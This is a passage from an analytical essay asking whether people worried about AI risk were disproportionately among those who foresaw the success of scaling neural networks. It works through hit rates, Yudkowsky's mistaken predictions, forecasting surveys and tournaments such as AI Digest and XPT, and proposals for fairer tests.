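Gwern left himself off the list. Adding him raises the total to six and, under most rules, also adds a risk thinker, so three of five becomes four of six (67 per cent) and none of five becomes one of six (17 per cent). But his is the weakest of the six hits because he explained GPT-3 after seeing it. He is not known to have met a strict belief rule by then, so under that rule adding him would lower the best score from three of five to three of six.

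Several others have a claim as good as his. Hinton and Fei-Fei Li backed large networks and large datasets before AlexNet. Gwern told Patel that GPT-3 had proved Kurzweil, Legg and Moravec right. He also said that the 2017 Baidu paper on scaling, which Greg Diamos co-wrote, should have been the most important paper of the year but that people more or less forgot it. Greg Brockman of OpenAI recalled that his team on the Dota 2 project kept expecting to reach a limit and never did. Jacob Cannell argued on LessWrong that the brain is a universal learning machine, an idea Gwern cites in support of the strong hypothesis.

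These six people bring the list to twelve. Some are hard to classify too. Hinton counts as a risk thinker only if evidence from 2023 is allowed, and Brockman only on a generous reading of the 2017 email about AI safety that he wrote with Sutskever. Cannell has clear ties to the community.

| List | All doubtful people counted as risk thinkers | Ties at the time of the later bets | No doubtful people counted |
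|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern's five | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| The five and Gwern | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| With six more | 7 of 12 (58%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

On the longest list, each person changes the share by only about eight percentage points, so misclassifying Amodei or Legg matters less. But the result depends more on who compiled the list. Adding Diamos's several co-authors at Baidu would lower the share sharply, while adding people who agreed with Cannell in old LessWrong posts would raise it. Gwern never meant his five names to be complete, so there is no natural place to stop adding people.

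### Hit rates

Comparing shares of hits ignores the sizes of the two groups. Risk thinkers were a small minority, so even a modest share could mean they did unusually well. The hit rate, the fraction of each group's members who were right, is the fairer measure.

Nobody knows how many people belonged to each group when these men made their forecasts and bets. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 300 risk thinkers and 10,000 machine learning researchers, with no overlap. The last column below gives the rough chance that 300 people picked at random from the 10,300 would include at least as many of the five men as that row's tally.

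| Disputed men counted as risk thinkers | Risk thinkers' hit rate | Researchers' hit rate | Chance of doing as well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3/300 = 1% | 2/10,000 = 0.02% | 1 in 4,200 |
| Two | 2/299 = 0.67% | 3/10,001 = 0.03% | 1 in 125 |
| One | 1/298 = 0.34% | 4/10,002 = 0.04% | 1 in 7 |
| None | 0/297 = 0% | 5/10,003 = 0.05% | Certain |

If all three men count as risk thinkers, the hit rate for risk thinkers is 50 times the rate for researchers. If only one counts, it is still more than eight times as high, but a lead that rests on one man could easily be luck. If none count, risk thinkers have a lower rate than researchers. Even the odds in the first row make the risk community look better than it should, because the calculation assumes that the five men reached their views separately and that Gwern, a member of that community, was no more likely to think of people he knew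 from it than of other people.

The invented sizes also matter. For the risk thinkers' lead to disappear, the group would need 15,000 members if three of the five were risk thinkers, but only 2,500 if one was. A group of 15,000 is implausible for the years before GPT-3 unless it includes casual readers of LessWrong.

A scorer also has to apply the same rule to the people who were right and to everyone else. If Sutskever counts as a risk thinker because of what he said in 2023, so does every researcher who became worried after ChatGPT, and the risk community is no longer just the few hundred people who worried in 2012. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 researchers became worried then. Risk thinkers would have three hits among 1,300 people, or 0.23 per cent, against two among the other 9,000, or 0.02 per cent. Their hit rate would fall from 50 times that of the other researchers to about ten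 times. An early cutoff date for membership takes some hits away from the risk community, but it also keeps out 1,000 people who foresaw nothing.

### People who belong to both groups

So far each man has been counted in only one group, which is artificial because Legg, Sutskever and Amodei were all machine learning researchers when they made the bets that matter most. If these three count in both groups, risk thinkers have three of the five hits and researchers have all five, so the shares add up to 160 per cent. The hit rates become 1 per cent for risk thinkers and 0.05 per cent for researchers. If the credit for each disputed man is split in half, risk thinkers have 1.5 of the five hits, or 30 per cent, but the half is arbitrary because nobody can say how much of Amodei's confidence in scaling came from each side.

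Separating the worried researchers from the rest is more useful. Suppose 100 of the 300 risk thinkers were also among the 10,000 researchers.

| Group (invented sizes) | Members | Hits on Gwern's list | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Unworried researchers | 9,900 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Risk thinkers outside machine learning | 200 | 0 | 0% |

Even on this count, the most favourable to the risk community, all the community's hits come from people who also built AI systems. The philosophers, forum writers and organisers who made up much of the community have no hits unless Gwern is added to the list. If worry alone improved people's judgement about neural networks, we would expect a few hits from this group too, though having none is unsurprising with 200 people and so few hits overall. The interesting comparison is between worried and unworried researchers, and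 its result depends entirely on how the three disputed men are classified.

### Yudkowsky and the misses

A group's share of correct predictions leaves out everyone who was wrong. The most important wrong prediction in the risk community came from its founder, Yudkowsky. In a 2008 blog post he made fun of people who presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea, and pointed out that neural networks too had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years. He told a commenter who signed as Marvin Minsky, "I'm no fan of neurons". Elsewhere he wrote that an ordinary artificial neural network resembles a brain the way a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and he saw no reason why intelligence should emerge from such a network.

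Yudkowsky was partly objecting to bad reasoning. Enthusiasts argued that because logic-based AI had failed, neural networks must be the answer, and he replied that ten thousand failures don't show what will work. He had no more faith in the logic-based programs of the time, which he thought would not reach general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon".

Gwern defended Yudkowsky in 2023, saying he had never denied that neural networks could work. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky's main objection was that nobody could see what they were doing, which would make them extremely hard to trust with great power. Gwern said Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern himself and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at the subject. He recalled that neural networks were so unimpressive in 2008 that even Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's work tirelessly, could boast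 of little more than winning a contest in reading handwritten digits.

Yudkowsky's other writing from that time supports the point about safety. In a 2008 paper on AI as a global risk, he counted neural networks among techniques that had grown more powerful over decades, but called them opaque and basically unsuited to building a safe AI. He feared that researchers would end up with mature, powerful methods that could produce a dangerous AI but not a safe one. He would have had little reason to fear this if he thought the methods were useless.

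Critics on LessWrong were not satisfied, and one collected Yudkowsky's remarks and asked whether someone who expected neural networks to succeed would have written them. A defender answered that the networks of 2007 did not point clearly to modern ones, which needed much faster computers, but conceded that the remarks counted against Yudkowsky's sense of which research would work. The defender also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous technology. The critic replied that he could have published a hash, a short code computed from a text, which reveals nothing at the time but later proves that the text already existed. Without one, nobody gets credit for a secret forecast. A hash would also have settled the questions about Amodei's unpublished document.

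Yudkowsky has since admitted a larger error than Gwern's defence covers. In his 2021 exchange with Ngo, he called GPT-3 only some evidence for Amodei's view. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought this approach could. He agreed when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong. Gwern reads this as doubt about one wave of neural networks, not about neural networks in general. But that wave was the one that mattered, and Yudkowsky was wrong about how far scaling would go as well as when.

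Yudkowsky should not be faulted for a prediction that a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum attributed to him. The critic recalled a Facebook exchange from the mid-2010s in which Yudkowsky supposedly expected symbolic AI (programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules) to reach AGI before deep learning. In January 2026, the critic looked up the old comments and added a note to the posts saying that the recollection was wrong in important details. It was also hard to reconcile with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Memories of who doubted or believed in neural networks need to be checked against dated texts.

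Yudkowsky's miss does not change the hit rates above, because he is already one of the 297 or more risk thinkers without a hit. Those rates treat the community's most influential thinker, who was wrong in public, the same as a reader who never expressed a view. A scorer could instead penalise only wrong predictions and leave out people who made none. If 50 of the 300 risk thinkers and 500 of the 10,000 researchers had gone on record about neural networks, the risk thinkers' three hits and the researchers' two would give rates of 6 per cent and 0.4 per cent, a lead of 15 times instead of 50. The lead shrinks because this example assumes that a larger fraction of risk thinkers spoke up.

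Researchers also made many wrong predictions. Gwern writes that in 2014, 2015 and 2016 eminent people routinely predicted that deep learning would fail, and that he knows of few who later admitted the mistake. Nobody has counted these predictions, so no one can say whether researchers who took a position did better or worse than risk thinkers who did.

The comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post by Ben Garfinkel, show how easily such a count can go wrong. Garfinkel had read the community's old papers and mailing lists and come to think that Yudkowsky's record was worse than his reputation. But he acknowledged that he had used the first examples that came to mind, which might well be a biased sample. A commenter objected that most people without a mixed record have no record, because they never made big claims. Both points apply to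 hits as well. Gwern's five names are also the ones that came to mind, and Garfinkel notes that people can be early simply because they are too confident, which can only be checked by looking at their misses.

### Gwern's second scoring

In the same 2023 defence of Yudkowsky, Gwern criticized several people on his 2020 list much more harshly than before. He wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that Legg had been wrong about important things. According to Gwern, half of Legg's confidence came from the growth of computing power, which was a sound basis, and half came from neuroscience discoveries that were supposed to show how the brain works. Gwern added that DeepMind has since abandoned or forgotten most of the research those discoveries inspired, and that very little of the transformer's design comes from the brain.

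Gwern thought Moravec had done "pretty good", but had paid too little attention to training, overestimated robotics and tended to expect things too early. He called Amodei a relative latecomer who had published little. He thought the "big blob of compute" had held up well, but Amodei's 2013 remarks to MIRI had not. He took these remarks to mean that an AI would have no particular goals and could easily be confined to answering questions by looking up facts and applying transparent logic. A reader replied that language models had turned out to be more like question-answering machines than people expected. Gwern answered that nothing inside them resembles a database or transparent reasoning. His criticism is fair as a judgement of Amodei's views on safety, but it does not concern the bet on GPT-3, so it is a poor reason to take Amodei off a list of people who foresaw scaling.

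If the second scoring replaces the first, only one hit remains, so the risk community's share is 100 per cent if Legg is a risk thinker and zero if he is not. The count fell partly because Gwern was addressing a different question. In 2020 he asked who had expected the achievements of the 2010s, and in 2023 he was discussing what people could have known in 2008, when Sutskever was a student and Amodei had not worked on AI. But a well-informed judge still went from five names to one in three years without learning of any new forecasts, so the tally depends heavily on the standard he had in mind.

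Gwern may also have remembered Legg's predictions too favorably. He told Patel that Legg had predicted a first general system for about 2019, somewhat human-like agents for about 2025 and AGI by 2030. The 2019 prediction roughly matches Legg's 2011 post. But Legg named 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI itself, so Gwern's version gives him several more years to be right.

### Hits that depend on one another

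Five correct forecasts are strong evidence of a group's judgement only if its members reached them separately, and these men did not. By Gwern's account, Legg updated the hardware trends Moravec and Kurzweil had drawn. Legg also wrote his thesis at the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber was a director. Amodei had seen improvement in speech recognition, and Sutskever persuaded him that it was general. Both then worked on GPT-3, so their two largest hits in language are the same event. Gwern followed Legg's blog, read OpenAI's papers on scaling and changed his mind fully when he saw what Sutskever and Amodei had built.

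A formula for averaging related measurements gives a sense of how much this matters. If n people's judgements have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. At ρ = 0, five people count as five. At ρ = 0.5, a value chosen only as an example, they count as 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding Gwern as a sixth at the same correlation raises this only to 1.71.

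A stricter method credits only the first person in each chain. Only Moravec would then get a hit for the hardware argument, which removes Legg's, and only Sutskever would get one for the bet on large networks, which removes Amodei's. With Schmidhuber's, that leaves three hits, none by someone known to have feared AI at the time. This method is too strict, because someone who checks an idea before adopting it still adds some evidence, though less than someone who arrives at it alone. Legg added his own evidence from neuroscience and put probabilities on his dates, Amodei had measured the curves at Baidu before he met Sutskever, and Gwern accepted the hardware argument only after watching years of results.

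A scorer who discounts the risk community's hits because its members influenced one another has to discount its misses for the same reason. Gwern says that nearly everyone on LessWrong who looked at neural networks in 2008 got the timing wrong, but many of them had read the same posts by Yudkowsky, so they may have made only a few independent errors.

### What holds under every rule

Under every rule, some people foresaw the success of large networks without fearing AI. Moravec and Schmidhuber always fall outside the risk community, as does Diamos, who found the same curves as Amodei. Fearing AI was also not enough to foresee that success. If there are 300 risk thinkers, 296 of them, including the community's founder, have no hit even under the most generous count, which includes Gwern.

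If the evidence that someone was a risk thinker must predate the bet, Sutskever's part in AlexNet doesn't count for risk thinkers. All three disputed men were working in machine learning when they earned their clearest hits. On the longer list, only Gwern and Cannell foresaw or recognised scaling from the community's forums, and both disagreed with Yudkowsky about scaling.

The claim that risk thinkers supplied most of the foresight holds only if we accept evidence from after the fact or read Sutskever's emails generously. Otherwise, even adding Gwern brings risk thinkers only to three of six. The weaker claim, that they were overrepresented among the people who were right, holds as long as at least one of Legg, Sutskever and Amodei counts and the risk community was not much larger than people suppose. Legg is the likeliest of the three to qualify before his forecast, because he worried about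 risk early and had ties to the Singularity Institute, so the weaker claim is probably true. But if only Legg qualifies, the claim depends on someone who expected the brain to supply much of the design.

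## Forecasting studies that sort people before the results are known

The tally of scaling pioneers included only people who had been right and assigned them to groups afterwards, so the risk community's share ranged from zero to 60 per cent. Three disputed men can be divided between two groups in eight ways, and anyone who knows the results can pick the division that suits their argument. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting people into groups first, then collecting their forecasts and waiting for the results. Each person then counts for the same group whatever happens, and those who turn out to be wrong stay in the record.

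Sorting people early doesn't make the groups representative, because people still decide whether to take part. The organisers also choose the questions, which may favour one side. Groups can also differ in several ways at once. People who worry about AI may also know more about it, so if they forecast better, their knowledge may be the reason.

### What machine learning researchers expected in 2016

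The best record of mainstream expectations before GPT-3 is a survey by Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts. In 2016 she emailed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 352 of them, about a fifth, replied. Among other things, she asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones.

Scott Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found no consistent bias. By his count, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90 per cent range. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it first did so that year.

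Grace's second survey makes the accuracy of the first look partly lucky, although the first seems to contradict the idea that the mainstream failed to see what was coming. In the summer of 2022 she put the same questions to a new sample. Nine milestones came earlier than these researchers expected, eight of them outside the 90 per cent range. About three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also expected that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but Alexander judged that a program had reached that standard in 2019.

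Alexander suspects that many respondents named a wait that sounded reasonable. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later, so respondents were about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait. Someone who always says "six years" will be nearly right about an event in 2023 if asked in 2016, but five years off if asked in 2022. The wording of the questions mattered too. The median answer was 2061 when Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 when she asked when machines could do the same for every occupation.

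Later events have made the 2016 answers look worse. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, but it did so about 40 years earlier. Even in December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

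Grace's survey also provides a baseline for Legg's forecast. His median for human-level AI was 2027 or 2028, at least 33 years earlier than her respondents' median, although they answered years after he published his. Part of the gap comes from her stricter definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some of the 352 respondents presumably gave early dates too, so it would be unfair to compare one well-known forecaster only with their median.

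Grace asked the researchers whether AI would be good or bad for the world, so in principle she could compare the accuracy of worried and unworried respondents, but Alexander scored them as a single group. The milestones also cover only what AI would do and when, so they don't show how many of the researchers expected larger networks to produce those advances.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments. The rest were mostly experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted under the institute's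 *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The experts also worried more than the superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3 per cent among the experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

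Neither group matches a side in the dispute about scaling. The typical expert put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent, which is too low for the belief rule, and so was worried only by comparison with the superforecasters. The experts had closer ties to effective altruism: 42 per cent had attended one of its meetups, against 9 per cent of superforecasters. They were also not a sample of mainstream machine learning researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in the field, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

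By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about what AI could do. For these four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
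| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less wrong on every question. One way to measure their lead is to divide their probability by the superforecasters' on each question and multiply the four ratios:

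2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65.

All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. The combined figure of 65 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent, but if they count as a single event, the fairer figure is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8. The comparison also doesn't show that worry improved the forecasts, because the more worried group was also the one that studied AI.

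The experts' lead disappears when all 38 questions are included. On questions in their own fields, they were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

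That is the most direct evidence so far on whether worried people forecast better, and it shows no advantage. But it is a weak test of AI forecasting, because the 38 questions included the price of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air. A person could be unusually good at forecasting AI but no better than others at forecasting green technology.

Worried and unworried participants may also have made forecasts too similar for a score to separate them. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. According to a passage of the report that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, experts and superforecasters differed little or not at all on how well AI would do on three benchmarks by 2030. The median superforecaster raised the chance of extinction from AI only to 1 per cent when asked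 to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The two sides disagreed much more about what powerful AI would do to people than about how soon AI would improve.

The tournament did include a question close to scaling itself, the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, but GPT-4 cost about $63 million, according to a leak cited by Astral Codex Ten. Participants also forecast the price of computation. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had published her own estimates in 2020. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* says that both price forecasts had already proved inaccurate but that Cotra's was bound to end up closer, and that it was still unclear whose spending forecast would be closer.

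### A survey of mostly worried people

A survey by AI Digest, a site that tracks AI progress, comes closer to testing the risk community. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast how far AI would have advanced by the end of 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and endangers humanity.

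Three-quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That roughly satisfies the belief rule. Half expected such machines by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
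|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
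| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, expected slower progress than occurred on two others, and expected faster progress on one. Their largest errors were about revenue, which they expected to be about half what the companies earned, and public concern, which they expected to be three times what it was. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the danger that its models could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it.

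Some of this accuracy depended on when people answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 25 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10 per cent above it afterwards. Because a few weeks' news changed the forecasts this much, a fair comparison needs both groups to forecast at the same time.

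Epoch AI grouped respondents by when they expected human-level machines, a belief related to worry about AI but distinct from it. Those who expected them by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected them later (averages of −0.014 and 0.059). A gap at least that large would arise by chance 39 per cent of the time if the two groups were equally good at forecasting. About 100 respondents gave a lower chance of disaster, which is enough for a rough comparison of more and less worried respondents.

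Some prominent risk thinkers did very well. Cotra came third, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the project's staff at 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. If ranks were random, three particular people would all finish in the top 41 about once in a thousand times. These three had put their names to their forecasts, so nobody singled them out after seeing the results. But they work on AI forecasting, which may explain their success better than their worry about AI risk does. A colleague also chose the scoring method and decided how each question had turned out, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

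### Early results for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest closed their survey about 2026 on 25 January 2026, and most of its questions cannot be settled until the year ends. Other forecasts for 2026 have already proved wrong. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems on a programming test by the end of 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent shortly after the panel's survey closed. The test had only 15 such problems, so the model had solved five.

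The panel did little better in spring 2026. All three groups gave median forecasts of between three and four hours for the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. An Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

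*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75 per cent. Yet even they underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

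Todd judges *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, with AI experts somewhat closer. This favours the risk community, but Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and chose which forecasts to compare after seeing the results. He also reports that his own forecast was too low. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 per cent by September.

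### How to test the claim over the next decade

These studies are weak evidence about who had foresight between 2009 and 2020. Only Grace's first survey collected forecasts in that period, and it had no question about scaling and did not compare respondents by how worried they were. The other studies began after GPT-3, when anyone could read the published scaling curves. Extending a known trend by a year in 2025 was much easier than what Sutskever did in 2012.

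*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It cites an experiment by Steinhardt, who attended the 2013 MIRI meeting with Amodei. Between 2021 and 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. To test the claim about foresight, the organisers would also have to sort people by how worried they are about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute could do this with its panel, since later rounds will include some questions about risk, according to a reply under *Introducing LEAP*.

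A good test would draw people at random from both conference authors and the staff of risk organisations. Before the forecasting began, the organisers would record each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, experience in machine learning and ties to the risk community. Everyone would give probabilities for the same questions in the same week. Some questions should concern methods, such as whether the best system in 2030 will still be a larger version of a current design, because a question about benchmark scores can't distinguish the strong scaling hypothesis from the weak one. The fairest comparison would be between worried and unworried people with similar experience, and both groups should have to beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.

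Such a test needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting the difference of 0.18 standard deviations seen in the 2022 tournament would take nearly 500 people per group. The tournament had about 80 per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 or more.

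Adding more people to the test would not help if AI improves unexpectedly fast one year, because everyone who gives high forecasts would do well on most questions at once. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines early also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, and many people who worry about AI expect such machines early. The test therefore has to run long enough to include slower periods, when people who habitually forecast high would do worse.

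The 2022 tournament will produce one long-range result in 2030, when its organisers check whether Bostrom says that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. If he says yes, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he says no, that will be hardly any evidence in the superforecasters' favour, because they gave that outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did.

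## What scaling foresight says about judgement on risk

Even if people who feared an AI catastrophe were overrepresented among those who foresaw scaling, they could still be wrong about the catastrophe. To get from their foresight to their judgement on risk, one needs four premises:

1. Legg, Sutskever, Amodei and Gwern foresaw scaling.
2. They were AI risk thinkers when they did.
3. What made them right is something that risk thinkers in general share.
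4. The same thing makes risk thinkers good judges of how dangerous AI is.

If all four are true, risk thinkers deserve more trust on AI risk than people who did not foresee scaling. Ngo's claim is only about who was right and who was worried, so readers who draw this conclusion from it have to supply the rest of the argument themselves.

### Who was right and who was worried

The four men did not foresee the same thing, and only Amodei seems to have held something like the strong scaling hypothesis before GPT-3. A defender can reply that forecasters needn't be exactly right to deserve some trust. Legg, Sutskever and Amodei each expected more from AI than most of their colleagues did, and each risked his career on that expectation. That supports a modest form of the premise. The argument doesn't apply to Gwern, who explained GPT-3 only after reading about it.

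It is harder to show that they were all worried at the time. Sutskever gave no known sign of worry when he helped build AlexNet, and on a strict reading he became a risk thinker only in 2023. Whatever he believed in 2012, he understood neural networks unusually well and came to fear what they might become, which is a reason to take the fear seriously.

That is a good argument, but a different one, because it relies on expert opinion rather than the risk community's record. It gives no reason to trust a philosopher or forum writer who shares Sutskever's fear. Anyone making this argument also has to account for experts such as LeCun, who backed the same networks but remained unafraid.

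*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* describes a friend of its author who rejected the case for AI risk until Hinton endorsed it. The post argues that the friend changed their mind too much, because nobody can forecast the course of AI as well as physicists could forecast the power of an atomic bomb, or even as well as climatologists can forecast warming. But it still gives the three pioneers' opinions more weight than most, because they stuck with neural networks when few others did. This standard is fair because it does not favour either side in advance. By the same standard, the post discounts the opinions of AI researchers whose own methods achieved less, including Judea Pearl, who worries about the risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't.

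### Three explanations of the overlap

At least three explanations could account for why some of the same people foresaw scaling and feared AI. They may have foreseen scaling because they were concerned about risk, since people who fear a technology have a reason to watch it closely. They may have believed that human-level AI was possible, which would lead them to wonder both how such a machine could be built and what it would do. Or they may have foreseen scaling through hands-on experiments and become concerned about risk separately.

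Each explanation implies a different pattern in who foresaw scaling. If concern improved people's forecasts, worried people who never trained a network should have foreseen scaling more often than equally interested people who weren't worried. If belief in human-level AI caused both the concern and the foresight, enthusiasts should have foreseen scaling as often as worried people did. If the foresight came from running experiments, unworried experimenters should have foreseen scaling as often as worried ones.

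Worried researchers can be more likely to foresee scaling even if worry doesn't improve their forecasts, because thinking that human-level AI is possible can lead to both worry and foresight. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers think human-level AI is possible in their lifetimes, and that 60 of those 100 worry about it. One in ten of the 100 foresees scaling, whether worried or not, and none of the other 900 worries or foresees scaling. Six of the 60 worried researchers (10 per cent) then foresee scaling, compared with four of the 940 unworried ones (0.4 per cent). The worried group's rate is more than 20 times as high, but among researchers who think human-level AI is possible, the rate is 10 per cent for both the worried and the unworried.

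Legg's belief in human-level AI best explains his foresight about scaling. He projected a date for it from the growth of computing power and feared that nobody would know how to make such machines safe by then. Hands-on work best explains the foresight of Sutskever and Amodei. Sutskever's experiments convinced him years before he showed any clear sign of worry. Amodei had discussed the risk with MIRI in 2013, but he got his confidence in scale from speech recognition at Baidu. Gwern is the closest case of concern leading to foresight, because his interest in AI risk helped lead him to Legg's forecasts, although he was not convinced until GPT-3.

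Worry about AI risk may have helped only one of the four men foresee scaling, and he has the weakest claim to having forecast it. The other evidence also gives little reason to think that such worry helps. Diamos measured the same curves as Amodei without any known interest in catastrophe, and Yudkowsky was more worried than any of the four but misjudged how far scaling would go.

One objection is that belief and worry developed together in the same small circles, so separating them is artificial. Torres notes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that Legg contributed to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001. But SL4's own description included strategies to accelerate the Singularity, the point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human understanding. People on the list were excited about powerful AI as well as afraid of it, which fits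 a shared cause of belief and worry better than it fits the idea that worry came first.

### Taking powerful AI seriously early

Defenders of the risk community can concede that worry by itself did not improve anyone's forecasts. They can still argue that risk thinkers share a willingness to take powerful AI seriously, and that this took good judgement when most researchers found the subject embarrassing. Anyone who reasoned from faster computers to human-level machines, and from there to a loss of control, had to keep following an argument that most of the profession refused to consider.

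Correct predictions about AI progress can change people's minds about AI risk. A commenter under *The AI people have been right a lot* recalls thinking that AI would come to nothing and that a report forecasting AGI by 2047 was absurdly optimistic. The commenter now thinks the risk community was right about how fast AI would improve, and calls that alone a huge reason to reconsider.

Enthusiasts who weren't worried took powerful AI just as seriously, which weakens this defence. Moravec and Kurzweil were projecting human-level machines from hardware trends before Legg published his date for them, and Schmidhuber's laboratory was building large networks for images before AlexNet. If taking powerful AI seriously early shows good judgement, then people with good judgement disagreed about whether to welcome it.

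Moravec and Schmidhuber expected machines to take over from humanity and welcomed the prospect. Their disagreement with Legg was therefore partly about values. They were closer to people worried about AI risk than to a typical researcher on whether humans would keep control. Someone who would rather humanity kept control can count their predictions as support for the risk community's concerns, even if they did not intend it.

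I. J. Good wrongly expected superhuman machines before the end of the twentieth century, which is a reason not to make too much of this agreement. People who are open to strange ideas adopt false ones as well as true ones, and a few successes aren't enough to estimate the proportion that are true. The early believers were also a selected group. Someone who expected AI to arrive on time and be a useful but ordinary tool had less reason to write books or join mailing lists about it, so the surviving writings probably make agreement about loss of control look more common than it was.

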